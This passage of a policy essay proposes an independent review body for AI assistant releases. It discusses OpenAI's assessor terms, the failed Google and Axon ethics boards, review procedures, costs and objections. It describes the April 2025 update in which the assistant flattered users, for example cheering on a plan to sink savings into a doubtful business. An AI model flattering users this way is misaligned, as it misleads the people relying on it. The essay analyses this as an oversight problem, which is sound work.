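The terms that OpenAI announced five weeks later partly answer that question. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. These rules protect OpenAI from gossip and remarks taken out of context, but they also mean that an engineer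 who is not on the list cannot give the reviewer bad news about the company without OpenAI being involved first.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees, she said, "tell you what you're missing". Investigators of the Challenger, Columbia and Titan disasters would probably agree, since they found that staff or contractors had known of the danger.

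### Design choices and two failed boards

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the decisions a company faces in creating a standing body to reduce the risks from its AI. The company must decide what the board is responsible for, which could include advising the directors, overseeing releases or hearing from whistleblowers. It must also choose a legal form. An internal committee is easier to set up than a separate organisation but also easier to control. The company then has to decide who sits on the board and who picks them, how the board reaches decisions and whether they bind the company, and what money, staff and information the board gets.

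Google's advisory council shows how a review board can fail when the company controls its membership. In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders, whom it had picked itself. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Nothing prevented Google from dropping the members, and it dissolved the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met.

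Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a board that worked for a while. In 2019 the company accepted its advice not to put face recognition in body cameras. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine of the 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The members had already raised the problem, but their vote was only advisory. Resigning had more effect than the vote, although a board can do it only once.

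### A proposal for one release

Suppose a developer wants to release a new version of an assistant that 20 million people use every week. The new version remembers past conversations and can send emails for the user. Nobody seems to have built a review body like the one proposed below, and the numbers of people, days and dollars are estimates.

The body has nine members, six specialists and three lay people. The specialists cover machine learning, security, statistics and clinical psychology, and at least one has run tests inside an AI company. They need enough expertise to follow a safety evaluation; Hau and Thum found that German banks whose supervisory boards knew less about finance lost more in the financial crisis. The lay members might be a teacher, a debt adviser and a retired bus driver, and there are three so that they can support each other. Hoogeveen and colleagues found lay people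 slightly better than chance at judging claims about human behaviour, and much of what could go wrong with this assistant depends on how people behave.

The body advertises the lay seats, whereas most medical boards rely on members' recommendations. Members serve for three years, with three leaving each year, and cannot renew immediately, because Short and colleagues found that auditors reported fewer violations in factories they had already visited. Everyone gets the same daily fee, because lower status seems to have kept lay judges in Croatia's mixed courts quiet.

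The body is a separate nonprofit with a five-year contract, so the developer cannot close it in a week, as Google did with its council. The developer pays a fixed amount each year into a fund that somebody else manages. Duflo and colleagues made auditors in Gujarat far more honest by combining a similar fund with random assignment and repeat checks.

On the first day of a review, the developer hands over the test results, the safety standard it wrote before testing, a record of every waiver of that standard, and every staff objection with the answer given. The waivers are included because NASA had got used to waiving its own launch constraint before it lost Challenger. Members do not see the developer's conclusion until the fourth day, so that they do not fixate on it.

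Two of the specialists, including one who has not reviewed this developer before, spend five days in its offices. They can use the model, repeat a sample of the tests and talk to any employee in private. Under the contract, telling the body about a safety concern never counts as a breach of confidentiality. The body's members have signed the same confidentiality agreement as the staff, so an engineer who talks to them is not telling anyone outside that agreement.

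Members work alone for the first four days, and each writes down a provisional vote, the fact that worries them most and their questions. This keeps them from copying one another's opinions. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiments, groups that started with different opinions shared more facts. The list of questions sent to the developer starts with those from lay members.

For each question, the developer names the person who did the work it concerns, and that person has three working days to reply in writing. "We have not tested that" is an acceptable reply, and it goes into the record. During the Columbia mission, an engineer's e-mail about inspecting the wing got no answer. If a question is unanswered after three working days, the release is delayed until it is answered.

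A lay member who is not satisfied with an answer can call for a second expert review without permission or a technical reason. So can a specialist or an employee of the developer. The body picks two specialists at random from a pool of about twelve, none of whom the developer pays, and gives them three days to investigate. English hospitals work this way under Martha's Rule, where calls from patients and families identified far more cases of deterioration than calls from staff, although a smaller share of the patient and family calls did so.

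When the body meets, people in the minority speak first. Lay members vote first, as they do in German courts. A release needs at least five votes in favour, including one from a lay member, and an abstention counts against it, as it does on medical boards. Members can also vote that they could not follow the argument, in which case the developer must explain it again before the final vote.

If the body refuses a deployment, the developer must wait up to 20 working days while it addresses the body's objections, and then the body votes again. If the body refuses a second time, only the developer's directors can overrule it, by a recorded vote with published reasons. Axon's chief executive could ignore his ethics board without a recorded vote or published reasons. A permanent veto would be stronger, but few companies would agree to one voluntarily, and the body will sometimes be wrong. A developer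 run like OceanGate would overrule the body, and only a regulator could prevent that.

After approval, the developer releases the assistant to 1 per cent of its users, about 200,000 people, for ten working days. Each week it asks 1,000 of them, "What did the assistant do that a sensible friend would not have done?" A similarly broad instruction helped radiologists in Williams and colleagues' study, and the GPT-4o trial suggests that asking users what they like is not enough. Users can also report problems directly to the second expert team.

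| Working days | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Members read alone and write down a provisional vote, a main worry and questions |
| 3 to 7 | Two specialists work at the developer's offices |
| 5 to 7 | Named staff answer the questions in writing |
| 8 to 10 | A second expert team investigates concerns that members or employees have referred |
| 11 | The body meets and votes |
| 12 to 21 | The developer releases the model to 1 per cent of users |
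| 22 | The body votes on the full release |

Most updates do not need 22 days. Three members, including one lay person, each spend a day reviewing a smaller update within three working days. Any of them can refer a concern to the second expert team or send the update to a full review.

To test itself, the body also has an outside official plant two flaws in the documents for each full review and remove them before the vote. Schroter and colleagues' reviewers found only about 30 per cent of the major errors, so the body should not assume it does better. Twelve flaws a year are too few to show whether lay members find what specialists miss. If five such bodies pooled their results, they would have 180 flaws after three years, of which the specialists might miss about 20. Three lay members who together find, on average, 11 per cent of the flaws that specialists miss would still have a one in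 ten chance of finding none of those 20.

Thirty days after each decision, the body publishes a log that records each question, whether a lay member or a specialist asked it, the answer, and what changed as a result. Six months later an outside specialist grades each entry as a catch, a false alarm or neither.

Suppose that the body handles six full reviews and 24 short ones a year, at a daily fee of $1,500:

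| Item | Days a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews: nine members, six days each | 324 | $486,000 |
| Visits to the developer: two specialists, five days each | 60 | $90,000 |
| Twelve second expert reviews: two people, three days each | 72 | $108,000 |
| Short reviews: three members, one day each | 72 | $108,000 |
| Training for three new members | 15 | $22,500 |
| Planting flaws and grading the log | 20 | $30,000 |
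| Three permanent staff | | $450,000 |
| **Total** | **563** | **$1,294,500** |

A lay member would work about 44 days a year and a specialist about 54. That rules out many people with full-time jobs unless their employers release them, so the body may end up with too many retired members.

### The April 2025 update under this proposal

OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it would have gone to a short review. One reason to have short reviews is that a body that saw only major new models would have missed the update.

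The documents would have included the testers' impression that something was off, because the body receives every staff objection, however vague. A member could then have asked a tester for two answers that felt wrong, alongside the old version's answers to the same questions, which would have been much easier to provide than proof.

Each of the three members would also have read 50 randomly chosen conversations from the trial, all from users who had agreed to this. If one conversation in a hundred contained obvious flattery, the 150 conversations would have included at least one example about 78 per cent of the time. At one in twenty, they almost certainly would have. A debt adviser does not need to know how the company trained the model to see the problem when the assistant cheers on somebody's plan to quit their job and put their savings into a doubtful business.

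She could then have asked how often this happens, and OpenAI would have had to admit that it had no release test to measure it. Any one of the three could then have called in the second expert team, which could have used the company's own research on emotional reliance to design a quick comparison of the two versions. The whole review would have taken about six working days, longer than the roughly four days OpenAI took to release the update, notice the problem and begin to withdraw it. But the new model would have reached only the trial users instead of several hundred million people.

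The review could also have failed. The testers might have struggled to find good examples, and the members might have enjoyed the flattering answers too. The members would also have seen figures showing that trial users were happy. A lay member who raised a doubt despite those figures would have been in the same position as OpenAI's testers, except with the power to order a check. This test also favors the proposal, because it is easy to design a review that catches a failure you have already read about. A fairer test would use failures that the designers do not know about.

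### Objections

Developers' main worry about outside review is that it will leak their secrets. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what outside reviewers could publish. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), the companies feared that reviewers working inside one laboratory might carry its secrets to another. Thieves also target reviewers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

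The body can reduce this risk by having members read documents only on the developer's machines. Members do not need the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the details of how the company trained it. For example, a lay member who wants to know what the assistant says to a man in debt has little use for either.

Secrecy does more damage to the published log. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on a single internal document, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, and Anthropic removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that when METR's staff saw much more, Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Readers can't check some of METR's conclusions as a result, although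 METR did list which kinds of evidence were missing. The body should also list the kinds of evidence missing from its published log, and should give the complete log to a regulator or, as Transluce plans to do, to a committee of the developer's board that does not report to the chief executive.

The full review takes about a month, which is a fair objection to it. A company that released five major updates a year would spend 22 weeks on full reviews, though it could work on the next model in the meantime. At six days per update, as in the April 2025 example, the total would be six weeks. The developer's staff would also spend about 44 hours answering questions in a full review if members asked 40, with a third taking three hours each and the rest ten minutes. A competitor without a review body would gain some time, which is a good reason for governments to require every developer to have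 one. Without such a rule, the developer could save time by starting the review while it is still running its own tests.

Capture is harder to prevent. The specialists who can follow a safety evaluation mostly come from the same few companies and know each other, and many will want to work for a developer later. The fund, the random choice of second reviewers and a two-year ban on jobs with the developer all help. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include disclosure of conflicts and a cooling-off period. But these measures don't make people judge their friends as they would judge strangers. Lay members help here mainly because they are independent, not because they lack expertise. A bus driver, for example, has no career in AI to protect and probably doesn't live with anyone who works at the company.

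The last objection is that the lay members will have little influence, as often seems to happen on medical boards and in Croatia's courts. This body gives them more power than those boards and courts did. They can call in a second team without anyone's permission, and no release goes ahead without at least one of their votes. But this power does not guarantee that they will notice problems. They may approve every release out of politeness or call for a second review every time out of worry, and a chair who wants a quiet meeting can discourage them without breaking any rule.

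The log and the planted flaws would show whether this was happening, though it might take three years. If by then the lay members have found nothing the specialists missed, and their questions have not led a specialist to find anything, the body should give two of their seats to specialists from other fields. It should keep the reporting line for users, which draws on far more than three people and costs little when nobody calls.
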